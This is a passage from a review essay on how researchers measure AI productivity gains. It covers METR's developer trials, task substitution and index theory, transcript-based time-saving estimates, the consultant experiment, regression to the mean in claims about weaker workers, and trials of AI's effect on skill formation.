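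But developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks. Depending on which group these belonged to, the range could stretch from 21% less time to 64% more. Losing 37 of 283 tasks can therefore leave even the direction of the effect uncertain, unless the researchers know something about why the tasks were lost. In this trial, developers most often dropped a task because it had proved too hard, and they said that the rule on AI had not influenced them. Developers who finished all their tasks were slowed down by 21%, close to the main estimate.

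Becker and colleagues ran a similar test for another gap in their data. They did not know how long developers would spend on corrections to 27 tasks still awaiting review. They assumed an hour of corrections for every such task in one group and none in the other, then swapped the groups. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

Neither Manski's method nor Lee's can correct for the withheld tasks, which are the main weakness of the second trial. Both methods require a list of everything that was assigned, and the withheld tasks were never on such a list. Any correction requires guessing how many tasks are missing and how much AI would have helped with them.

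TFD (2026) tried such a guess in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis of METR's published data. TFD estimated the overall time saving at 6%, with 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest. This pattern would be expected if developers can tell where AI helps, but the evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and did not report margins of error. Estimated savings for individual developers went up to 25%.

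TFD then assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones gained more. If the missing tasks gained seven points more, the difference between 12% and 5%, the average rises from 6% to 9.5%. The same calculation for the developer who gained 25% gives 28.5%. These two results average 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

TFD calls this a rough heuristic, not a best guess. It assumes a lot of missing work, given that METR found that up to half of developers had withheld some tasks, not that half of all tasks were missing. But it also assumes that AI saved only modestly more time on the missing tasks than on the others, whereas the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of the time. If one task in five were missing and AI saved 60% of the time on each, the overall saving would be about 17%, assuming all tasks were equally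 long. The trial's data are compatible with both scenarios, and with much larger or smaller gains.

### Other ways to run the trial

METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Developers who would refuse to work partly without AI for weeks might agree to a day or two. These changes address the reasons developers gave for not taking part, but a short trial can cover only a small part of their work.

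Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, because they would do all their tasks under the same condition. But more developers might refuse to take part, since they could end up without AI. The trial would also have less statistical power, because it would randomize 57 people instead of 800 tasks.

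*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes doing without the control group, so that nobody has to give up AI. Researchers would estimate how long a set of tasks would take a person without AI, then time people doing them with the latest model. With 50 tasks that take an hour each, this would cost around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in fields such as cybersecurity. Any error in the estimated times would also distort the result. If researchers estimated 80 hours for tasks that take 40, they would double the apparent speed-up. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts for tasks without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, so they explained only about a third of the variation, even though these developers knew their projects extremely well.

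Records of people's ordinary work with AI are easier to get. METR's list of *Notes* describes a study by Amy Deng, who used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper bound on productivity gains. An upper bound is a sensible aim because people choose which tasks to give an agent and would not have done all of them by hand. But the transcripts contain no work done without AI, so here too someone has to estimate how long the work would otherwise have taken. METR is also considering more careful questionnaires, even though developers' perceived speed differed from their measured speed in its first trial.

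METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks that suit AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

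This design avoids several of the second trial's problems. Everyone has AI, so people have less reason to refuse, and only the hours a person actively works count. Counting time this way makes it easier to time work with agents, but a model that runs for hours on its own can look as quick as one that answers at once. The pilot used only one task, on which progress is easy to measure, and the ratio may be quite different for other research.

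The 1.8 figure also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. If the Opus 4.6 group made nearly all of its improvements in the first half of the session, a slightly better result with Fable 5 could count as a large time saving. People who care about the final program might then see little difference between the models.

More fundamentally, the pilot compares two AI models, whereas uplift compares AI with no AI. For people working towards the same result,

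speed with Fable 5 ÷ speed without AI = (speed with Opus 4.6 ÷ speed without AI) × 1.8

and the pilot does not measure the term in brackets. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be alone. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the answer would be 1.8. If it made the task take 19% longer, as AI did in METR's first trial, the answer would be about 1.5.

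Researchers can't take the missing number from METR's earlier trials, because those used different models, people and tasks. They could add a group that works without AI, but they would again have trouble persuading people to join it. Some members of that group might also never match the Opus 4.6 group's result, however long they worked, so they would have no finishing time to compare.

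## How a changing mix of tasks alters the measured gain

People shift towards tasks that AI has made quicker (task substitution), so how much faster AI makes someone depends on which tasks a researcher times. The gain is usually larger for the tasks people do now than for the tasks they did before they had AI.

### Three measures of one working day

Suppose an analyst spends an 8-hour day writing scripts and reviewing colleagues' work. A script takes 2 hours by hand and half an hour with AI, while a review takes an hour either way. Before AI, the analyst wrote 2 scripts and did 4 reviews a day. With AI, the analyst writes 8 scripts and still does 4 reviews.

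| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old day: 2 scripts, 4 reviews | 8 hours | 5 hours | 1.6 |
| New day: 8 scripts, 4 reviews | 20 hours | 8 hours | 2.5 |

In its May note, METR calls the first ratio uplift on old tasks and the second uplift on new tasks. The third measure, uplift in value, is the factor by which the day's work has become more valuable. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define all three. Write t for the time each kind of task takes, x for the number of such tasks in a day and u for the value of the day's work, with 0 for before AI and 1 for after. Then

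uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

uplift in value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

where Σ adds up all the kinds of task. If the value of the analyst's day is the square root of scripts times reviews, it rises from √8 to √32, so it doubles. An employer would usually care most about this number, but no clock can measure it. A manager who counted only scripts would report a fourfold gain.

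Uplift in value lies between the other two if people divide their time in the most valuable way and if doubling every task doubles the value. With AI, the analyst could have done 1.6 times as much of everything on the old list in 8 hours, which would have been worth 1.6 times the old day. The analyst chose the new list instead, so it must be worth at least that much. The new list takes 20 hours by hand, so without AI the analyst could have done 40% of it in a day. The analyst chose the old list instead, so it must have been worth at least 40% of the new one, which means the new day is worth at most 2.5 times the old one.

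Statisticians face the same problem when they measure the cost of living, with money in place of the hours measured in AI studies. Pricing last year's shopping basket (a Laspeyres index) misses the benefit of switching to goods that have become cheaper. Pricing this year's basket (a Paasche index) overstates that benefit, because people would not have bought all those goods at the old prices. The economist Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change lies between the two.

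The ordering can fail when people misjudge what AI is good for. Suppose AI halves the time for reviews and does nothing for scripts, but the analyst believes the opposite and so moves from 2 scripts a day to 3. Uplift is then 1.33 on the old tasks and only 1.25 on the new ones. Such mistakes are plausible, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. People may also spend time on a task to learn how to use AI, and any benefit from that comes later.

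### Tasks that are worth doing only with AI

The gap between the measures depends on how easily one task can replace another. If every script needed two reviews, the analyst could not change the mix, and all three measures would be 1.6. The measures differ most when AI makes it practical to do tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

Suppose AI doesn't speed up any of a worker's ordinary tasks but cuts a side project from 40 hours to one. The worker gives up one hour of ordinary work in an eight-hour day to do the project. That day's work would have taken 47 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 47/8, or about 5.9. But the worker had never thought the project worth 40 hours. If it is worth as much as two hours of ordinary work, the value of the day has risen by an eighth, from eight hours of ordinary work to nine.

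METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks", after the luxury car, for tasks that people seldom did until AI made them much faster. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them started building personal apps once Claude Code could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, so the time saving looks enormous. But he had built almost none before, which they take as evidence that the apps were not worth much to him. They suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows modestly.

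The same problem arises when researchers know only how much faster AI makes certain tasks and how much of people's time those tasks take up. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for the gain in output:

output with AI / output without = [(1 − s) + s·β^(ε−1)]^(1/(ε−1))

Here, s is the share of time the tasks took before AI, β is the factor by which AI speeds them up, and ε, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily people switch to tasks that have become quicker. The table shows the gain when AI makes 10% of someone's work five times as fast.

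| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 (time shares stay the same) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

A survey that asks people what share of their time they spend on AI-assisted tasks measures the share after AI. A researcher who treats it as the share before AI can be wrong by a factor of more than four. With both shares, a researcher could estimate ε. The analyst spent half the day on scripts both before and after AI, so ε is 1, and the formula gives the correct doubling. Cunningham also proposes asking people which tasks they would do without AI, or adding an artificial delay to AI tools and observing which tasks people drop.

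### Time savings estimated from transcripts

Records of conversations with AI contain only tasks that people chose to do with it. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) studied 100,000 of these conversations for Anthropic in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. Claude read each one and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%, making people five times as fast.

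In a test of its judgement, Claude estimated the length of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the real time. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, not much worse than the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, although Claude saw only a title and a description. The result is encouraging, but it tests only one of the two estimates and only for software. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

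METR shows how such savings turn into a gain for the whole economy. People use Claude regularly for about 11% of the tasks in O*NET, a US catalogue of what each occupation does, after weighting by wages. If AI makes these tasks five times as fast, output rises by about

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18

which METR gives as roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, this matches Tamkin and McCrory's own figure of 1.8% a year. For speed-ups this large, the formula is accurate only if people keep spending the same share of their time on each task.

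The result may be too low, because the 11% is based on the tasks people did before AI and may miss some of the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made quick. The logarithm already accounts for some switching, though, and without any, the gain would be just under 10%.

METR thinks the result is more likely too high, because people also switch between tasks within a single O*NET category. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on documents, one on short memos and nine on contracts. AI makes writing memos five times as fast but doesn't help with contracts. The worker starts writing far more memos, and now spends five hours a week on memos and five on contracts. The transcripts show a fivefold speed-up and documents still take ten hours a week, so the calculation treats all ten hours as five times as productive. But AI would have reduced the time needed for the original week's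 documents only from 10 hours to 9.2.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that people probably bring Claude the tasks it suits best, and that the transcripts leave out time spent checking and finishing the work. Checking alone can take up much of the saving. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version. If someone reviews everything, this work can't become more than 3.7 times as fast, even if the AI answers instantly.

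In January 2026, Anthropic lowered its estimate of extra productivity growth across the economy from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year, after multiplying each time saving by how often Claude succeeded at that kind of task. The estimate fell to 1.0 for requests that came through its programming interface, which businesses build into their own software. The assumption about how easily the tasks in a job substitute for one another, which can't be determined from the transcripts, mattered at least as much. Without the adjustment for success, the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 points with an elasticity of 1.5.

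Surveys that ask about whole work activities find much smaller savings. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports an average saving of 1.9% across 156 activities, with one of the highest, 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. These figures are compatible with the 80%, because people may use a chatbot for only a small part of an activity.

### Transcripts and code from software engineers

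In her study of METR staff, Amy Deng found that AI made seven people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the work they did with Claude Code in January 2026. She measured their time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, and had an AI judge estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but there were only 34 of those, and most were lower than the judge's.

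Task substitution was large even in this small group. One person reviewed eight of their own code changes and judged that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. The person with the 13-fold saving kept more than two agents running at once on average. Running agents in parallel may be a real advantage that a trial of one task at a time would miss, or the extra agents may have been doing less important work.

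The staff also did other things. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, which AI makes four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times. Even this figure measures uplift on new tasks, and the value of the day's work may have grown by less.

The research group Epoch AI applied a similar method to finished code instead of transcripts. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when someone contributed, their work was estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

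No engineer could do that much by hand in a day, so the rise probably reflects AI in some way. The size of the rise is less certain, because the 2% is only two days out of 101. In the third quarter of 2025, the share was 0.7% of 422 days. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, enough to move many days across the 24-hour threshold. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI these engineers would have built less or built something else. Some of the code may also never have been useful to anyone, like the extra code in the studies of firms that was never released.

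### When researchers choose the tasks

The gain measured in an experiment also depends on who chooses the tasks. In METR's trials, developers chose their tasks knowing that they might get to use AI, so the result is closest to uplift on new tasks, except that it leaves out the tasks they withheld. The two trials may also have measured different mixes of tasks, since some developers attempted different kinds of work once they had agents. A trial that gives everyone the same tasks avoids this problem, but its result depends on which tasks the researchers picked.

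An experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, shows how much the choice matters. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 of the firm's consultants in 2023 and first released the results that September. Everyone first did a task without AI to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to prompt it. The firm told supervisors who the top fifth of participants were, so people had a reason to do well.

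About half of the consultants, 385, worked on 18 linked tasks for launching a new shoe, from generating ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to these tasks from simple prompts. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, and interviews with details that changed the answer. The researchers revised this case until GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful human guidance.

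| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

With AI, consultants did the shoe tasks better and faster. On the brand case they were also faster, but wrong much more often. Their rate of correct answers was 19 percentage points below the control group's, or about 23% lower, though the paper's abstract describes them as 19% less likely to be correct. The prompting materials seem to have reduced accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups is only weak evidence of this. Almost everyone who had access to AI used it (97.6%),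 so the effect of being offered AI is nearly the same as the effect of using it.

Because the researchers chose the tasks by testing GPT-4 on them, they largely determined the direction of both results in advance. But that choice did not guarantee that skilled consultants, working in their own field and free to ignore the AI, would often accept its wrong answer. The experiment cannot show how much of a consultant's work resembles the shoe tasks and how much resembles the brand case, so nobody can average the two results into an overall effect on consulting. Which tasks AI helps with also changes as models improve, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

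The experiment also suggested that AI helped weaker consultants more. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that AI users who scored in the lower half on a first task, about a new drink, improved by 31% on the later shoe tasks, while those in the upper half improved by 11%. These figures leave out the control group. Some of those who did badly at first were probably just unlucky and would have improved without AI.

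Letting people bring their own tasks doesn't show where AI helps and where it hurts either. The developers in METR's first trial did each task only once, so the average slowdown of 19% could mean that AI slowed almost every task a little, or that it slowed some badly and sped up the rest. Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

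### What a stopwatch leaves out

If Dell'Acqua and colleagues had recorded only time, AI would have looked helpful in both halves of their experiment. Even a manager who read the brand recommendations might not have noticed that some were wrong. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' arguments more coherent, including when their conclusions were wrong.

The measured gain in quality depends on who marks the work and what they are asked to judge. For the shoe tasks, business students gave the AI users marks 30 to 34% higher than the control group's. When GPT-4 did the marking, the gain was 17 to 19%. When design students with experience in footwear rated the creativity of single shoe ideas, without seeing the rest of the work, the gain was 12 to 14%.

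Lijo suggests reporting time saved and extra errors side by side, together with the cost of an error at which AI stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

For the brand case, this is 11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes for the group with prompting materials and 6.8 / 0.139 ≈ 49 minutes for the other AI group. AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and correct a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes. The control group spent less time than that on the whole case, but a company that invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than 48 minutes of work.

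AI can also slow people down while improving the quality of their work. Lijo cites a trial in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on reasoning. A study that measured only time would have found just the slowdown.

People can save time by checking less, and they are likely to if they trust a model too much. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which may not behave as a person would. The reviewer checked financial briefs written by another model, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. It caught every error when Lijo told it the true rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it had before, and 22.5% of the briefs still had an error when it finished.

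The amount of work in a task can change too. Some developers in METR's second trial said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests (code that checks whether other code works) depending on whether they had AI. Suppose a repair takes an hour with or without AI, but the result with AI includes tests that would have taken another 30 minutes to write by hand. Comparing only the time taken shows no gain. Counting the full 30 minutes for the tests gives an uplift of 1.5, but a developer who would have left them out evidently didn't think they were worth half an hour. As with the analyst's day, the gain in value lies somewhere between the two figures.

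## Whether AI helps weaker workers more

Many studies find that AI helps weaker workers most, which narrows the gap between them and stronger ones. The customer-support agents and the management consultants both fit this pattern. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, cites research in which inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones.

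Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern in an early trial of ChatGPT. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including managers, marketers and grant writers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, for a $10 fee that they could more than double by writing well. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model, and were told they could use it for the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Experienced people from each occupation graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from.

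In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT cut the time for the second task by 40%, from an average of 27 minutes, and raised marks by 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely marks vary). They used the mark on the first task as their measure of skill. Each extra point on the first task went with an extra 0.41 points on the second in the control group, but only 0.14 in the group with ChatGPT. This implies that someone who began two points below average gained about 1.1 points more from ChatGPT than someone who began two points above. ChatGPT saved about ten minutes at every level of skill.

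A trial in Kenya found the opposite. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners and gave some of them, chosen at random, a business adviser built on GPT-4. The published version reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But the adviser made businesses that had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups didn't seem to differ in what they asked or the advice they got, only in which advice they followed.

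The Kenyan result depends on the difference in effect between two halves of the sample. Such a difference is about twice as uncertain as the average effect across the whole sample, so a trial needs roughly four times as many people to measure it as precisely.

### Low scores that rise without help

A score on any one day reflects both skill and luck. If half of the variation in a baseline score is noise, someone who scored 20 points below average is probably about 10 points below average in skill and lost the other 10 to bad luck, such as an unsuitable topic or a harsh marker. The bad luck will probably not repeat, so this person will score about 10 points below average next time with no treatment at all. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In general,

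expected next score − average = r × (first score − average)

where r, the reliability of the test, is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people.

Suppose r is one half, and AI adds 5 points to everyone's score. The table gives scores relative to the original average.

| First score | Next score without AI | Next score with AI | Change from first score, with AI | Difference from similar people without AI |
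|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | −5 | +15 | +5 |
| +20 | +10 | +15 | −5 | +5 |

A before-and-after comparison can make AI appear to help weaker workers enormously and harm stronger ones, even when it helps both equally. Comparing weaker workers who have AI with weaker workers who don't gives the right answer, because both groups recover equally from bad luck in the first measurement.

Noy and Zhang made this comparison. Controls who scored two points below average on the first task were only about 0.8 points below on the second, even without ChatGPT. The slope between first and second scores was flatter still in the ChatGPT group, and regression to the mean can't explain that difference. The Kenyan trial also had low-performing controls, but the consulting figures leave them out.

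In a study with a control group, noise in baseline scores tends to hide a narrowing of the skill gap rather than create a false appearance of one. Suppose AI closes half of the gap in true skill, so that someone 10 points below average gains 5 points more than an average person. People who scored 20 points below average on a test with a reliability of one half are, on average, only 10 points below in true skill, so they also gain an extra 5. The study would find that AI closes a quarter of the gap in baseline scores instead of half.

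Researchers can also avoid regression to the mean by measuring skill separately from the task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 1,174 Argentine adults, grouped in advance by education, answered an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher without AI but only 0.14 higher with it, so AI closed about three quarters of the gap. Regression to the mean could not have produced this result, because people's education doesn't change by chance between tasks.

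### Full marks and borrowed text

A test that is too easy can also make AI appear to help weaker workers more. Suppose AI would raise everyone's score by 30 points, but the test is capped at 100. Someone who would have scored 50 without AI now scores 80, while someone who would have scored 85 gains only 15 points. A harder test would show that both gained the same.

The Argentine researchers piloted their task to make sure it was neither too easy nor too hard, and scores with AI remained well spread out. Noy and Zhang's seven-point scale also left room for higher scores. Judging by the control group's slope, someone who got 6 on the first task could expect about 4.8 on the second without ChatGPT, more than two points below the maximum. The Kenyan study had no ceiling, since a business can always earn more.

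The quality of ChatGPT's own text seems to have held back the strong writers in Noy and Zhang's trial. A third of the people with access said they submitted its first answer unedited. Those who did edit were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and those who edited longer didn't get better marks. Markers gave raw ChatGPT output about the same marks as the work of participants who had used ChatGPT.

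The narrower gap in the trial is compatible with ChatGPT simply doing the writing for nearly everyone who used it. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used it, and skill on the first task did not predict who did. If ChatGPT had determined all the users' marks, only the other 20% would show the usual link between the two tasks, a slope of 0.41. The slope for the whole group would then be roughly 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.08, which is close to the measured slope of 0.14, given the margin of error.

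The narrower gap between weak and strong writers is still real for an employer who buys press releases. But it doesn't mean that the weaker writers learned to write better, or that their judgement contributed anything. If everyone submits the AI's text, a better model will raise strong writers' marks too, and the gap will stay closed.

*Verified, not generated* suggests that results differ because AI levels performance when it supplies reliable work or expertise, but widens gaps when users have to decide what to accept. For example, text written by AI is not much use to a shopkeeper who has to decide whether to cut prices. This explanation fits the Kenyan trial and the consultants who trusted GPT-4's wrong advice about brands. However, it comes from comparing a handful of studies that differ in many other ways, and the exceptions may not be rare. In the randomised trial reported in *Learning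 behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), AI raised assignment scores for students at every tier of university and every level of prior knowledge. In Python programming, the gains tended to be larger at higher-ranked universities, although this could be due to chance.

### Skill at using AI

People also differ in how well they use AI, and this skill may have little to do with how good they are at the work. A poor writer, for example, may be very good at telling a chatbot what is wrong with a draft. If the two skills are largely unrelated, dividing people into weak and strong workers could miss the trait that most affects how much AI helps them.

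Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, looked for a trait that predicts who gains from AI among 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or anything except language models. ChatGPT raised exam scores on average, but neither university grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. Gains were largest among students with high "AI interaction competence", meaning skill at writing prompts, checking the answers and refining them. Students with low competence gained little or did worse.

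This is suggestive, but the researchers measured competence by asking students to rate themselves before the study, so the measure may partly capture confidence or interest. The first exam included questions about prompting and about AI's tendency to make things up, and the final exam overlapped with it, so being good with chatbots partly meant already knowing the subject. The researchers randomly assigned access to ChatGPT but could not randomly assign competence, so anything else that distinguishes competent users could be the reason they gained more.

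Comparing experienced AI users with new ones has the same weakness, and selection on gains makes it worse. Suppose AI adds four tasks a week for half of a firm's staff and nothing for the other half, and practice makes no difference. Everyone tries it in January, and the average gain is two tasks. By June, the people it doesn't help have stopped using it. A researcher who compares the remaining users with beginners will find that the remaining users gain four tasks and the beginners gain two, and may conclude that six months of practice doubles the benefit. The developer in METR's first trial who had long experience with Cursor and seemed to be faster with AI may have kept using Cursor because it suited their work.

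A better test gives training or practice to people chosen at random. The consulting experiment gave prompting materials to randomly chosen consultants, and if anything the materials made them less accurate on the brand case. Anand and Idan randomly gave some of the less knowledgeable students a roadmap of topics to study with ChatGPT, and found that it made their results more even. This is better evidence about the effect of guidance on what to study than about the effect of skill with AI.

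Skill at using AI may also overlap with ordinary education. In Argentina, the better-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better, which could be why AI did not close the gap completely.

### What people can do afterwards

Uplift doesn't reveal how much people could do if the AI were unavailable, or whether they could spot its mistakes. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the work people produce with AI from the change in their unaided ability. Write K₀ for unaided ability before a period of AI use and K₁ for unaided ability afterwards. Then

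effect on skill = (K₁ − K₀ with AI) − (K₁ − K₀ without AI)

In a randomised trial, K₀ is the same in both groups on average, so researchers can compare the groups on a final test that everyone takes without AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports such a test, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on exercises and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the exercises. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes only, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT ("GPT Base"), or with "GPT Tutor", which gave hints but not answers. Both chatbots used GPT-4.

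| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and then lowered exam scores by 17%. The 17% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. A researcher who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were very successful. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

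GPT Base and GPT Tutor differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base got only about half of the exercises right when asked for the answer. Its wrong answers could therefore have caused the harm. But students did not do noticeably worse on exam questions where GPT Base tended to make logical errors on the matching exercise, so Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students used it as a crutch. Laptops are an unlikely cause, because the GPT Tutor classes also had them.

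Marks were more equal during practice with AI, but not on the exam. The researchers measured inequality with an index based on each student's share of all the marks, which falls even if every student gains the same number of points. An equal gain of 14 points, the average for GPT Base, would reduce the index by more than a quarter. The researchers also tested whether AI affected different kinds of student differently, and found little or no evidence that it did.

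Adults learning a new tool at work may be in a similar position. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

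The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or 0.74 standard deviations. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group was not clearly faster. Four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the control group learned more despite finishing less of the material. Shen and Tamkin suggest that running into errors and fixing them helped people learn.

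Both trials are often quoted as finding a 17% loss, but the figures mean different things. The Turkish students' scores fell by 17% of the control group's average, which is about 5 marks out of 100. The programmers' figure is in percentage points. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* gives their average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, so those with AI scored about a quarter lower. (A difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points.)

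Contamination was a serious problem in the coding trial's pilots. In the first, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, which had stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Their result also comes from people working in a hurry. They told participants to work as fast as they could and paid everyone $150 regardless of how they did on the quiz, so participants had little reason to study the code.

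### How people used the AI

The recordings showed that participants used the assistant in several ways. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who asked conceptual questions may have been more interested in Trio or better programmers to begin with.

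*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem in a study of logic puzzles. When people later worked without AI, those who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker players probably asked for help more often, so the gap could exist even if the help did no harm. The researchers also randomly varied the cost of asking, so comparing people by that cost would be a safer way to estimate the effect. The Turkish trial randomly assigned a chatbot to each class, so its results are much better evidence that the design of a tool matters.

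### Trials that found lasting gains

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Supervisors kept the control group from using AI, and about 70% of the students allowed to use it did. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, and it also wrote better essays without AI.

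Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. Those who mainly asked for explanations seemed to keep their gains, while those who had ChatGPT write for them did not. Only about seven students, or 9% of the AI users, had ChatGPT write for them, and they had chosen to use it that way.

The trials may disagree because they rewarded different things. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. In the Turkish trial, practice scores counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to get the right answers by any means. The programmers were told to finish quickly. No trial has varied only these incentives, so this explanation remains a guess.

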